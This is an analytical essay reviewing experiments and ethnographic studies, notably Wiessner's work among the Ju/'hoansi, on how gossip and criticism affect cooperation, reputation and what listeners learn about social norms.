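Afterwards, everyone played a *trust game* without notes or fines. An investor could send up to 10 points to a responder, the experimenter tripled them, and the responder decided how many to return. People who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 points on average and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 6.4 points and 32% among those who hadn't. The option to fine had no significant effect on either. The effect of gossip therefore continued after people could no longer gossip, though the trust game had only two rounds and followed immediately.

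Many participants failed to log in or dropped out, so experimenters filled up to five of the 16 places in a session and always gave five points. The main results above exclude these stand-ins' choices, but real players still played with them and wrote notes about them. When Wu and colleagues included the stand-ins' data, the results were similar, though the effect of gossip on contributions was slightly weaker (p = 0.062).

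### Mistakes and lies

In the experiments so far, players had little reason to lie, which is why Sommerfeld and colleagues called their design a "benign world". Some notes were still wrong. One player in Wu's experiment told several groups that a person had given 11 points, which was impossible under the rules.

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* describes a study by Fonseca and Peters (2018) that examined inaccurate gossip more directly. People played a repeated trust game, and new partners learned about a player either from a previous partner's gossip or from an accurate factual summary. Cooperation fell below the level with accurate summaries when the experimenters distorted the gossip, but it improved when players introduced the inaccuracies themselves.

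These results make sense given what people lied about. Most liars exaggerated, either to punish someone who had behaved badly or to help the person they were writing to. If Ruth tells Ines that Karl took five portions when he took three, the report is false but still gives Karl a reason to behave better. A false report that Karl was generous would remove that reason. The calculation in the previous section counted only reports that reversed the facts, so it would overstate the damage from lies like Ruth's.

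In a later experiment by Peters and Fonseca, gossipers lied twice as often when they were competing with one another. But Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) report in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* that this had no notable effect on trust.

Giardini and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 students in Valencia. The students played ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four, and then had five minutes to tell others who "cooperates" and who "does not cooperate". They repeated both stages in new groups. Finally, two randomly chosen leaders picked teams for one last round with a larger multiplier. In one treatment, only the team that contributed more was paid for that round, while in the other both teams were paid.

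Students in the competitive treatment contributed more, especially as the choice of teams approached. Giardini and colleagues attribute this to partner choice, but leaders chose partners and everyone could gossip in both treatments. The treatments differed only in rivalry between teams, so comparing them can't show what gossip or partner choice adds.

In Giardini and colleagues' experiment, senders could begin a message with "I know that" or "Someone told me that". The researchers classed 22% of the first kind as false and 39% of the second, which suggests that people distance themselves from a claim when they are lying. In the competitive treatment, generous players were more truthful. The researchers reason that these players had more to gain if others could tell who was generous. Across both treatments, though, a player's contributions explained only about 6% of the variation in truthfulness.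 Some of the messages classed as false may also have been honest disagreements, because senders had to describe a range of contributions with a yes or a no, and the researchers judged each message by whether its target had given more than the group average.

### Fear, choice of partners or learning the norm

*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* objects that most experiments compare gossip with a situation in which players have no reputations at all. This is true of the main comparisons in the experiments by Feinberg and Wu, where players in the control conditions entered each new group knowing nothing about its members' pasts. An automatic display of past contributions might have worked as well as the notes, or better. Sommerfeld's experiments do compare comments with the actual record, but they measure how well donors direct their help, not whether a group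 that relies on comments would stay as generous over time.

Wu and colleagues list three ways gossip might raise cooperation. Players may worry about their reputations, readers may respond to what they learn about particular people, and notes may convey what behaviour is acceptable.

Worry about reputation has the best evidence of the three. Contributions in Feinberg's gossip version were higher in the first round, before anyone had read a note, so the difference can't come from what players wrote. Worry may not be the only cause, though, because telling people that others can write about them may also remind them that there is a standard to meet.

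Responses to particular people are harder to isolate. Dores Cruz and colleagues distinguish between helping or harming someone because of their past conduct and choosing whether to deal with them at all. Sommerfeld's donors could respond only in the first way. Feinberg's voters could exclude people, and contributions rose by a further 13 points out of 60 when they had this power. But the vote simultaneously removed low contributors, cost them their earnings, and let the others give with less risk. The experiment also had no version with votes but no notes, so it can't separate the effect of gossip from that of exclusion.

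None of the experiments separates learning the norm from gossip's other effects. Wu's players could see what everyone in their group had given whether or not they could gossip, so they didn't need notes to learn what was usual. Notes could add a judgement, but the judgements conflicted. One published note called a player who had given five points "fair", while another called someone a "dinkbag" for giving five in every round. A newcomer who read both would not know whether giving half was enough. The more trusting behaviour after gossip had ended might mean that players had learned a norm, but they might equally have concluded from four fairly pleasant rounds that the other participants were decent people.

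A cleaner test would show players notes about people they will never meet and assure them that nobody can write about them in turn. If they still contributed more, neither fear of being written about nor choice of partners could explain it. The notes would also need to include what happened to the people they described. Feinberg's and Wu's players wrote their notes before the next round began, so they could describe and condemn an act, and one of Wu's players even urged readers to be unpleasant to the person described, but they couldn't report what happened to that person afterward.

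## What listeners learn about norms from talk about others

When Ruth tells Ines about the three portions, Ines can learn what Karl is like and what people may do at the street's suppers. According to *How ‘who someone is’ and ‘what they did’ influences gossiping about them*, De Backer and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of gossip. Reputation gossip is mainly about the person. In what they call strategy learning, listeners learn norms and other know-how from the event, and it hardly matters who was involved.

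In *Gossip as Cultural Learning*, Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs (2004) argued that one of the main functions of gossip is to let people learn the rules of their society by hearing what happened to others who broke them. Parents, for example, would rather tell a child about someone who was run over while playing in the road than have her learn the danger by seeing it happen. Baumeister and colleagues also expected stories about breaches to teach more than stories about good conduct, because someone who hears that a man obeyed the law may still not know what the law was. They did not claim that teaching is people's motive for gossiping.

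They use "cultural learning" to cover more than norms. Their opening example is one author's father, who wanted to return magnetic bed sheets to a company that had gone bankrupt and eventually got his money back through his credit card company. Listeners learn a useful way to recover money from this story, but little about what a community punishes.

### What students said they had learned

Baumeister and colleagues asked 58 American undergraduates for the most interesting gossip they had heard in the past week, month and year. The students supplied 172 stories, mostly about friends and acquaintances, with 15% about strangers or celebrities. For 64% of the stories, they said they had learned something they could apply to their own lives. The researchers could classify 88 of the lessons the students wrote down. Of these, 82 were general, such as "Don't cheat in school", and six concerned a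 particular person.

The question probably accounts for part of this striking ratio. A student asked for something to apply to her own life will tend to offer a maxim, even if she mainly learned from the story that her roommate lies. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledged that asking for the most interesting gossip may also have raised the share of stories with a lesson. And a general lesson need not be about a norm. "Long distance relationships are difficult to manage" is general, but it implies no disapproval of people who try. "Infidelity will eventually catch up with you" is closer to sanction information because it connects an act with a consequence.

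Students who reported more negative emotions on hearing a story were also more likely to say they had learned from it. Their emotions were unrelated to whether the story reflected badly on its target. Baumeister and colleagues took this as evidence that listeners care more about the lesson than about the person. Alternatively, upsetting stories may simply feel more instructive.

These findings reflect only what people believed they had learned. The researchers didn't check whether the students already knew the rule, or whether their friends would have agreed that it was one.

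Baumeister and colleagues also cited a 2001 study by Baxter, Dun and Sahlstein on how people learned their rules for relationships. Gossip was the source of 18% of the rules. One participant learned not to date more than one man at a time after hearing negative comments about a girl with several boyfriends.

### When a report teaches the opposite

That participant heard both what the girl had done and what people thought of it. If she had heard only that the girl had several boyfriends, she might reasonably have concluded that girls there could do as they liked.

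A small calculation shows why. Suppose Ines is new to the street and thinks it equally likely that a one-portion rule exists and that it doesn't, so she gives the rule a probability of 0.5. If the rule exists, she expects any given guest to take extra with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, she expects this with probability 0.5. Now she hears that Karl took three portions, and nothing else. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted the news, gives

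P(rule | act) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

Her belief in the rule has fallen, because people take extra more often where no rule forbids it.

Suppose instead that she also hears somebody complain about Karl. She thinks such an act would draw a complaint with probability 0.6 if the rule exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, since a few people will grumble anyway. Then

P(rule | act and complaint) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.060 / 0.085 ≈ 0.71.

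The same act now leaves her fairly confident that the rule exists. The table adds two other things she might have heard.

| What Ines hears | Her belief that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Karl took one portion | 0.62 |
| Karl took three | 0.29 |
| Karl took three and somebody complained | 0.71 |
| Karl took three and nobody complained | 0.15 |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for similar ones. The act multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the complaint multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A complaint outweighs the act only if it is more than 2.5 times as likely with the rule as without it. If Ruth complains about nearly everybody, with probability 0.6 under the rule and 0.4 without it, her complaint multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Ines then gives the rule a probability of about 0.38, which is lower than when she started.

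Baumeister and colleagues seem to be right that listeners can learn more from a breach than from good conduct, but in this example they do so only if they also hear the judgement. For a listener who wants to know the rule, a report that leaves out the judgement is worse than no report.

The calculation assumes that Ines would have heard about the portions whether or not the rule existed. But Ruth chose to mention them, and as Baumeister and colleagues noted, repeating a story is a sign that the teller finds it significant. If Ruth would be three times as likely to mention extra portions on a street with the rule as on one without it, her mentioning them triples the odds that the rule exists. Together with the 0.4 for the act, this raises Ines's belief to about 0.55, even though Ruth has expressed no opinion. An experienced listener may therefore recognise a complaint that a newcomer would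 take as a mere statement of fact. The clue is unreliable, though, because people also mention many things that nobody minds.

What Ruth chooses to report can also mislead Ines. Ruth is unlikely to mention that the household next door took one portion, although each such report would multiply the odds that the rule exists by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Two of them would cancel out the report about Karl. Somebody who hears only about the guests who took extra, and hears no judgement of them, can conclude that the rule doesn't exist on a street where most people follow it.

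The damage depends on how sure the listener already is of the rule. A long-standing resident who is 99% sure would still be about 98% sure after hearing about Karl. But five such reports, each about a different guest acting independently, would bring even her down to about 50%.

Listeners can also give complaints too much weight. Baumeister and colleagues described research by Eder and Enke, who found that if the first person to respond to gossip doesn't challenge it, nobody else does later. They thought this probably helps gossip to transmit cultural information, since each new hearer's agreement adds to the evidence. But people who go along with Ruth out of politeness aren't independent witnesses. If Ines multiplies the odds by six for Ruth and again for each person who nods, she may become almost certain of a rule that only Ruth cares about.

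### Talking about a breach that everyone saw

*Gossiping about Deviance* (Peters, Jetten and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which students saw someone break a norm, and in one of them the students then talked about it. The researchers showed pairs of students who didn't know each other a two-minute video of a campus courtyard. In one version, a woman dropped an empty drink can. In another, she picked up a can and put it in a bin, and in a third, she walked past it.

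In the first study, 114 students watched the video without discussing it, then rated statements such as "I have learned about how I should behave" on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 3.7 among students who saw the woman drop the can, 3.8 among those who saw her pick it up, and 2.7 among those who saw her walk past. The differences surprised Peters and colleagues, who had expected gossip to make norms clearer, because these students had not gossiped.

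In the second study, another 128 students had five minutes to discuss anything in the video in pairs. Pairs who had seen someone drop the can talked about litter for an average of 69 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those who had seen someone pick it up and five seconds for the control group. The students then rated how much the conversation had clarified the norms. Ratings averaged 3.9 in the group that saw the can dropped, 3.5 in the group that saw it picked up and 2.9 in the control group. Each extra 83 seconds of talk about litter was associated with a rating about one point higher.

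Peters and colleagues did not set how long each pair talked about litter, so we can't conclude that the talk clarified the norm. Pairs may have talked about the incident longer because they found it instructive, and pairs who never mentioned litter had little reason to credit their conversation with teaching them anything about it. The first study found a gap of about one point without any conversation, so the two studies together are better evidence for the effect of seeing a breach than for the effect of gossiping about one.

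People can also feel clearer about a norm without knowing more about it. In the first study, Peters and colleagues asked how much the university's students approved of each behaviour, and the answers did not depend on which video people had seen. Participants seem to have already known that dropping litter was wrong, since its average approval rating was only 1.9 out of 7. The groups did differ in how common they thought some of the behaviours were. Those who had seen the can dropped rated walking past litter as more typical (4.5) than those who had seen it picked up (3.9), though the difference was only just significant. Estimates of how often students dropped litter did not differ.

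This result loosely fits the calculation. An act on its own is mainly evidence of what people do, and these students were already so sure of what people approved of that one dropped can did not change their view. A video of a less familiar act, on which students had no firm opinion, would have been a harder test.

Unlike these students, Ines did not see what happened. She missed the supper and has only Ruth's word for it. Students who saw a can fall could judge the act for themselves. Their partners often disapproved after that video, but from this the students learned only whether others agreed.

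Good and bad conduct had similar effects in both studies. Peters told the Association for Psychological Science (*Gossip May Create Community*) that people can learn as much from discussing heroic behaviour as disgraceful behaviour. But her participants spent about twice as long discussing disgraceful behaviour, so outside the laboratory people may still hear more lessons about what to avoid.

### What hearers conclude about themselves

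Knowing the rule is of little use to Ines unless she applies it to herself. In *Tell Me the Gossip* (2014), Martinescu, Janssen and Nijstad concluded that gossip about other people is a valuable source of knowledge about oneself. The University of Groningen explained in its announcement that hearers implicitly compare themselves with the person they hear about. Negative gossip also made people worry that others might talk about them in the same way. The researchers, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Why We Gossip*, describe this as a concern for one's reputation that "generates fear".

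This fear gives a listener a reason to follow the rule, but she can feel it without learning anything new about the rule. Ines could have known about the one-portion rule for years and still feel a jolt on hearing how people talk about Karl. In that case, she has learned that people on this street notice and pass things on. She might respond by taking only one portion, or by taking her second when nobody is looking. One of Baumeister's students drew the lesson that "People usually find out what you try to hide", which would discourage taking a second portion in secret, but not every listener will have drawn it.

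### Stories told in front of the child

Families also retell a misdeed in front of the person who committed it. These retellings convey much the same information as gossip, often to a small child, but they aren't gossip because the target is listening.

The psychologist Peggy Miller, Heidi Fung and their colleagues have compared how families in Taipei and European-American families in Chicago tell stories about young children's past experiences. Miller, Fung and Mintz (1996), in *Self-Construction Through Narrative Practices*, treated this storytelling as part of early socialization. In 192 hours of video from homes in the two cities, the researchers found nearly 900 such stories, told at very similar rates in both places.

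Miller, Wiley, Fung and Liang reported in 1997 that the Taiwanese families were more likely than the American families to use the stories to teach. These families referred openly to moral rules and pointed out what the child had done wrong. The American families told stories more for entertainment and worked hard to show the child in a good light.

When a Taipei child hears that she drew on the wall, that this was wrong and that there is a rule against it, she doesn't have to work out the norm from the act. If a family tells the same story as a joke, the child hears about the act and everyone's amusement, and might learn that drawing on walls pleases people. The Chicago children may still have known just as many rules, because their parents may have corrected them on the spot and used the stories for other purposes.

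Listeners may learn much the same lesson whether or not the person being discussed is present. *Outside Looking In* (Budhoo, 2024) showed 197 students short videos in which a speaker told a listener something bad about a third person, who was either present or absent. A teacher might hear that a colleague had broken his leg, or that he had sworn at a student. The students generally thought remarks were most useful to the listener when they were relevant to the listener's own job and reported a broken norm, whether or not the third person could hear. But these were onlookers' guesses about a fictional listener, so they don't show what real listeners learn.

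### Whether hearers act on it

Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, measured people's behaviour, whereas the studies by Baumeister, Peters and Martinescu deal with what people believed or felt. They ran a ten-round online contribution game for groups of six arranged in a circle. In some games, players could see what their immediate neighbours gave but not what the other three players gave. In some of these, each player could also exchange up to two short private messages per round with the player opposite.

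Jolly and Chang could trace the effect of hearsay because each participant's chat partner could see two players whom the participant could neither see nor write to. If those players' contributions affected the participant's later choices more when chat was possible, the information had presumably come through the partner. The researchers found that each extra point an unseen player gave predicted an increase in the participant's later giving that was about a tenth of a point larger in games with chat than in games without it. Participants also came to like unseen players more if those players had been generous.

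This is the best evidence here that people adjust their own conduct after hearing about others, though the effect is small. Players gave more after hearing about generous players and less after hearing about mean ones. A player who cuts her own contribution after hearing that two people have given almost nothing has learned from gossip that giving little is normal, or that she would be a fool to give more. This resembles Ines hearing about the three portions without a complaint.

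Groups that could chat nevertheless gave more on average than groups that couldn't, so their messages must have had some effect besides spreading bad examples. Players may have urged one another to give, or given more because they had made a friend. Jolly and Chang's estimates relate one player's contributions to another's, but they don't show whether adding a complaint to a report changed its effect. Researchers could test this by having partners report the same low contribution with and without disapproval. If the calculation above is a fair guide to how people reason, reports with disapproval should raise giving, or at least reduce it less than reports without it.

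None of these studies followed participants long enough to show a lasting change in behavior. Jolly and Chang's players adjusted their contributions within a single game, and Peters and colleagues handed out their questionnaires within minutes of the video. The recordings from Taipei and Chicago document how families told their stories, but they don't show whether a child who had heard about the wall drew on it again. The closest evidence of persistence comes from Baumeister's students, some of whom attached a lesson to gossip they had heard up to a year before. They remembered the stories, but they may have thought of the lessons only when asked for them on a questionnaire.

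## Criticism and gossip in small-scale societies

People who share a camp have to go on living with whoever they criticise, unlike most players in the experiments. The Ju/'hoansi live in the Kalahari, in northwest Botswana and northeast Namibia. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner took notes on their conversations in 1974, when they still lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and again in 1996 and 1997, after they had settled in permanent villages and come to rely mostly on government rations, wages, pensions and craft sales.

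Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, used 308 conversations to study how people enforce norms. She set aside blocks of three or four hours to note whatever groups of more than three people talked about, and recorded what came of any criticism over the following days, weeks or months. Criticism occurred in 171 conversations and praise in only 22. In the rest, people told stories or exchanged news without judging anyone.

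People praised good hunters, musicians and healers, but they praised someone for being generous only once. Wiessner explains that praise threatens equality. Even a thank-you suggests that sharing is more than routine, and may leave the receiver in debt. A Ju/'hoan child would therefore hear about generosity mostly when somebody had failed to show it. Children were always present when a group criticised someone.

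### Who criticised whom, and for what

People could raise several issues in one conversation, so the 171 cases of criticism covered 235 issues. The last column gives the share of issues that a group of three or more people raised together.

| Issue | Times raised | Raised by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of obligations to kin | 43 | 28% |
| Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 84% |
| Acting like a "big shot" | 29 | 100% |
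| Making trouble, including malicious gossip | 27 | 78% |
| Keeping apart from others | 26 | 100% |
| Land and politics | 22 | 95% |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 100% |
| Inappropriate sexual behaviour | 20 | 85% |
| Jealousy over possessions | 15 | 53% |

People who felt that a relative had neglected them usually complained alone. Others were reluctant to join in because they couldn't tell why the relative had not helped. They said they "do not know their hearts". Complaining of neglect also showed that the speaker still cared about the relationship. Somewhat similarly, Dutch adults in the diary study by Molho and colleagues were more likely to confront an offender when they had suffered the offence themselves.

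Karl's offence at the supper belongs in the second row, which accounts for only 14% of the issues, although theories of cooperation are largely about people like him. Only five of the row's 32 cases concerned people who worked too little, even though every camp had capable adults who produced far less than others. According to Wiessner, people did not bother to criticise the habitually lazy, stingy or greedy, but thought less of them, and those people had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. This is close to indirect reciprocity, and a record of conversations misses this part of the sanctioning. Wiessner acknowledges that her notes could not reveal cases in which people quietly withdrew their help.

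Women and men started criticism about equally often. Of the 138 complaints for which Wiessner tabulated the sex of both sides, women started 72 and men 66, but 110 of the complaints were against men. Men raised 95% of the complaints about land and politics, while women raised 73% of those about stinginess and greed. Women also started all eight complaints about sharing meat. The men kept quiet but suggested in private that they would give the offender nothing from their next kill. Wiessner thinks they left the criticism to women because a quarrel between men was more likely to turn violent.

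People considered "strong", such as good hunters, healers and mediators, started criticism about twice as often as anybody else and were targets about twice as often as people of average standing. Criticising too much did some harm to a person's reputation, and others called anyone who did it often or harshly an "angry, sharp, or biting thing". The most respected landowners seem to have understood this, because they held back in 28 of the 45 group criticisms they attended.

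### Criticism that the target could hear

Mockery, joking or pantomime made up 22% of the 171 cases, outright complaint 41%, harsh criticism 35%, and criticism accompanied by violence 2%. Joking was often a first step. Wiessner describes two men whom others teased for acting like big shots. When neither changed, the criticism grew harsher over the following days. One left for a few weeks after people refused to share meat with him. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it widely.

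Among the Ju/'hoansi, the target of criticism was present or within earshot in 69% of cases. In another 21%, the target's close relatives were present and were clearly going to pass the criticism on. In the remaining 10%, neither the target nor such a go-between was there, and people were gathering support for a later punishment. Someone with a grievance might also call it out in the evening, loudly enough for people at every hearth to hear.

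When someone complains in front of the whole camp, everyone hears the complaint and knows that the others have heard it too, which theorists call *common knowledge*. Because everyone starts from the same report, public complaints may prevent some of the disagreements that undid cooperation in the models of reputation, though people may still differ about a complaint's merits.

Most of this was not gossip in the usual sense, because the targets could usually hear it. But the 69% can't be taken as the share of all Ju/'hoansi criticism that was open. Wiessner recorded only conversations among more than three people, so a talk like the one between Ruth and Ines could not have entered her sample. People who want to keep a remark from its target will usually tell one person they trust, so the study must underestimate secret gossip by an unknown amount. Still, it shows that people who criticise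 in a group need not hide it from the offender, even when they are looking for allies. In 44 cases the main outcome was group opinion rallying against the target, and the target was fully absent in only about 17 cases in the whole study. So at least 27 of those 44 took place where the target or close relatives could hear.

Wiessner gives several reasons why the Ju/'hoansi could criticise each other so openly. Any adult could criticise any other, so the burden didn't fall on one person, and because equality was the ideal, being mocked did little damage to a person's reputation. The target also usually kept enough support to remain in the camp, because everyone present took part in only 43 of the 128 group criticisms. In the others, some people sat silently or talked about something else. Wiessner says that in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi she never saw anyone punished for staying out of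 it, whereas some theorists suppose that people punish offenders for fear of being punished themselves if they don't.

News of criticism rarely left the camp. The exceptions were news of sexual misconduct and violence, which could affect other groups, and entertaining stories, such as the humbling of a big shot or a drunk. People complained most about the neglect of kin, but these complaints rarely reached other camps, so the stories that did would have given outsiders a distorted idea of what a camp's members objected to.

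### What the criticism achieved

| Main outcome | From one critic (43 cases) | From a group (128 cases) | All (171 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 27 | 39 | 66 |
| Group opinion rallied against the target | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Target took or considered corrective action | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Target defended himself or herself | 6 | 2 | 8 |
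| Departure for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Refusal to share or interact | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Most commonly, in 39% of cases, the target heard the message and did nothing visible. Wiessner estimates that about a third of these complaints, or 22 cases, still changed the target's behaviour. In 1974, for example, a respected cattle owner listened in silence to long complaints that he was acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He later remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and handed out the meat. Adding the 22 other cases in which the target took or considered corrective action gives 44 out of 171, or about a quarter. This total may include some targets who only thought about reforming, and it may leave out other effects of rallying opinion.

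Saying nothing was often wise. Four of the eight cases in which targets defended themselves ended in violence.

Wiessner concludes that criticism from a group has more force than criticism from one person, since 63% of individual complaints got no visible response, compared with 30% of group criticisms. Much of that gap comes from counting rallied opinion as a response, even though the critics themselves were the ones who rallied. Corrective action followed 14% of group criticisms and 9% of individual ones. Groups and individuals also criticized different things. Old people who fell ill, for example, tended to blame neglect by their relatives, who knew they did this and carried on as before.

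Only two cases ended in ostracism. In one, a woman left the area after repeated harsh criticism of her relationships with men from a neighbouring people. Exile could be temporary. One of the best hunters went to live in the hills after people accused him of incest, but close relatives kept visiting him, and by 1996 the community respected him again. The Ju/'hoansi usually wanted to correct offenders without losing them, because a small camp can't easily replace a hunter or someone who looks after the children.

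All these figures need careful interpretation because Wiessner had taken her notes for other purposes, did not sample at random, and covered different villages and months in the two periods. One offence could also lead to several conversations, so 171 cases of criticism do not mean 171 offences. In the 1990s, people spent months complaining about an ageing village leader, largely over how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed. A few long disputes like this could greatly change the percentages. Wiessner reports significance tests but treats her results as descriptive for this reason.

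### Jealous critics

The last row in the table of issues, jealousy over possessions, covers the 6% of complaints that the Ju/'hoansi themselves judged to be pure jealousy. Others eventually told these complainers to be quiet. In 2020, however, Wiessner wrote in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* that Ju/'hoansi gossip sessions had changed behaviour little, perhaps because some 30% of the gossip stemmed from competition and jealousy.

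The two figures probably measure different things. The lower one includes only complaints that the community dismissed, while the higher one also includes competition, and people may well take a rival's complaint seriously. In the earlier data, jealousy, big-shot behaviour, and land and politics together make up 28% of the issues, which may be roughly how Wiessner arrived at 30%, but this is a guess.

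The 30% figure is also not the share of false reports. A jealous neighbour can be right that Karl took three portions, and Ines would learn as much about the rule from her as from anyone else. Jealousy matters more if it leads people to invent or exaggerate offences, or to complain of things that break no rule. Open criticism offers some protection, since others can tell the critic to stop, as they did in 12 of the 171 cases. If Ruth slanders Karl to Ines in private, only Ines can object, and she may not know the story is false because she wasn't at the supper.

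### Whether bystanders punish

Researchers disagree about how common *third-party punishment*, or punishment by someone other than the victim, is in small societies. The Mentawai, who grow food in the rainforest of an Indonesian archipelago, expect offenders to pay their victims in goods such as pigs, fruit trees or cooking pans. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) summarises an analysis of 444 Mentawai transgressions that found no evidence of third-party punishment. Victims and other aggrieved parties demanded the penalties. Outsiders often mediated, and their involvement was associated with renewed cooperation between the two sides.

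Wiessner observed 333 cases in village courts among the Enga, a people of about 500,000 in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Local leaders preside over these courts, and between 30 and more than 200 people attend. Third parties rarely punished offenders. More often they helped them pay compensation and so return to the community, but they gave less and less help to repeat offenders and free riders. A bad reputation therefore hurts an Enga offender mainly when he needs other people's help to settle a case. He also gets to tell his side in public, unlike someone who is gossiped about in private, and Wiessner thinks this makes false or incomplete information less of a danger.

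In the manuscript *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues come to nearly the opposite view. Their coders read 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 largely non-industrial societies and found third-party punishment in about 37% of the passages and punishment by the victim in only 3%. The researchers estimate that 94% of the societies had at least two passages with confirmed evidence of third-party punishment.

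These percentages don't measure how often people punish. The researchers found the passages by searching for topics such as offences, sanctions and social control, and they acknowledge that ethnographers are probably more likely to record public punishments than private ones. A public beating is more likely to appear in a book than a victim's refusal to speak to a thief.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as punishment. The manuscript includes any action that leaves someone worse off because of an offence, so gossip, ridicule and ostracism count alongside beatings and fines, and its results do not separate them. By that standard, most of the 128 group criticisms among the Ju/'hoansi would be third-party punishment. A researcher who counted only fines, seizures and attacks would find very little third-party punishment in the same camps.

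The definition does not explain everything, though. Garfield and colleagues also describe severe punishments without formal courts. Among the Copper Inuit of Arctic North America, an avenger could be chosen to execute a killer, and Tlingit clans in southern Alaska killed their own members for incest. The nature of the offence may matter too. Wiessner cites research by Mathew and Boyd indicating that punishment can push reluctant warriors into fighting for their group. Bystanders have less reason to risk a quarrel over a stolen pig, which is mainly its owner's loss, than over a warrior who lets the whole group down by staying at home.

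### Whether talk replaces punishment or comes before it

*Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems*, by Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, reviews the argument that small communities can control free riders with little effort through gossip, ridicule and ostracism, while larger ones need heavier punishment because people can hide among strangers. The direct evidence on community size is mixed, according to the review. It also reports that in games played in 15 diverse populations, at least some people in every population were willing to punish unfairness that had not harmed them. So people in small societies are inclined to punish, even if they seldom do so in everyday life.

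Some comparative evidence fits the idea that talk can serve as punishment. Garfield and colleagues studied 131 largely non-industrial societies and found that reputational punishment was associated with egalitarianism and the absence of food storage, while material punishment, such as fines, was associated with storing food. One plausible reason is that people without stores are hard to fine. According to a Comanche explanation quoted in the study, people knew of no harm in marrying relatives but avoided it because they "didn't want the people to make fun of them". Apparently the prospect of ridicule was enough to uphold the rule.

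Wiessner describes such talk mainly as the start of punishment. People complained angrily before they stopped sharing, and argued before they fought. People who complained harshly were unlikely to share with the target until the anger passed, so all but the mildest complaints carried a threat of material loss. In the 1990s, one village agreed to stop sharing with a family because of the wife's drinking and affairs and the children's unruliness. The villagers even asked Wiessner not to give the family anything, and kept up the pressure until the family moved away.

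Refusal to share, departure and ostracism together followed only 14 of the 171 criticisms, which is consistent with both accounts. Talk may have been enough by itself, or it may have worked because people believed that worse would follow, so that the threat seldom had to be carried out.

Between 1993 and 2003, the Ju/'hoansi seem to have become less able to follow up their complaints with punishment. Homicide and other serious breaches rose sharply, and offenders often faced few consequences. Wiessner attributes this to rapid change and the arrival of alcohol, which made punishing so risky that even people willing to make some sacrifice held back. This suggests that criticism had worked partly because stronger punishment could follow. The evidence is weak, however, because alcohol also makes people more violent, and people in permanent villages could not move away from a quarrel as easily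 as before.

In the survey of 57 countries by Eriksson and colleagues, people did not generally think a breach had to be punished. They rated doing nothing highest in 31 countries and an angry remark to the offender highest in the other 26. Among the sanctions, they considered gossip the most appropriate in 17 countries and ostracism in only one, Thailand. The breaches were fairly minor, such as wearing headphones at a funeral.

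People in countries that approved more of gossip also said they used it more, and these countries tended to be richer and to approve less of physical confrontation. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip may partly replace harsher sanctions as living standards rise. They ran the survey only once, so it can't show such a shift, and their method of standardising the ratings would by itself make approval of one sanction look somewhat opposed to approval of another. They also used convenience samples, including many students, and did not study small-scale societies.

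Approval of gossip is greater in rich countries full of strangers, which would be odd if gossip were mainly a tool of small communities. Perhaps people in those countries can leave serious offences to the police and courts, and need gossip only for the minor ones that the survey asked about. The Ju/'hoansi had to deal with both serious and minor offences largely by talking.

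## Storytelling and cooperation in hunter-gatherer camps

The Ju/'hoansi did most of their complaining by day. After dark, they gathered around fires and mostly told stories. In *Embers of society* (2014), Wiessner compared day and night talk using 174 conversations from her 1974 field notes. Each involved at least five people and lasted at least 20 to 30 minutes. Complaint, criticism and gossip made up 34% of the daytime conversations, and stories only 6%. At night, stories made up 81%. *Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014), a University of Utah press release, adds that complaint and gossip fell to 7% at night, and talk about food and other economic matters fell from 31% to 4%.

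The night figures come from a small sample. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Campfire stories may have sparked early societal learning* (2014), 122 of the conversations took place by day. That leaves 52 for the night, of which about 42 were stories. Wiessner left out short conversations, and a good story is more likely than a complaint to hold five people for 20 minutes, so stories probably took up less than 81% of all night talk. But she applied the same rule to daytime conversations, so the rule can't explain so large a contrast between day and night.

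Some of the daytime criticism was unjustified. Wiessner writes that envy motivated about a third of it, according to an extract from the paper in textsavvy's *Night School*. That figure may be the source of the 30% she later gave for competition and jealousy.

### What people learned at the fire

Most of the night stories were about people the listeners knew or knew of. They covered hunts, fights over meat, marriages, affairs, murders and truck breakdowns. Many would count as gossip under Robbins's broad definition, but they had little of the harshness of daytime talk. Storytellers did not moralise or praise heroes, and they avoided disparaging anyone. Wiessner was sure that listeners drew unspoken lessons from the stories, but she recorded what people said and did not test what the listeners had learned.

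She thinks that day and night talk taught different things. By day, people dealt with particular disputes over food, land, equality and obligations to kin. At night, listeners could learn how whole institutions worked, such as marriage, trance healing and *xaro*, a system of exchange in which partners promise each other help in hard times. People might complain by day that somebody had diverted a *xaro* gift, and at night tell of long journeys that people had once made to visit their exchange partners. A child who listened would learn how the system was supposed to work and what people had tried when it failed.

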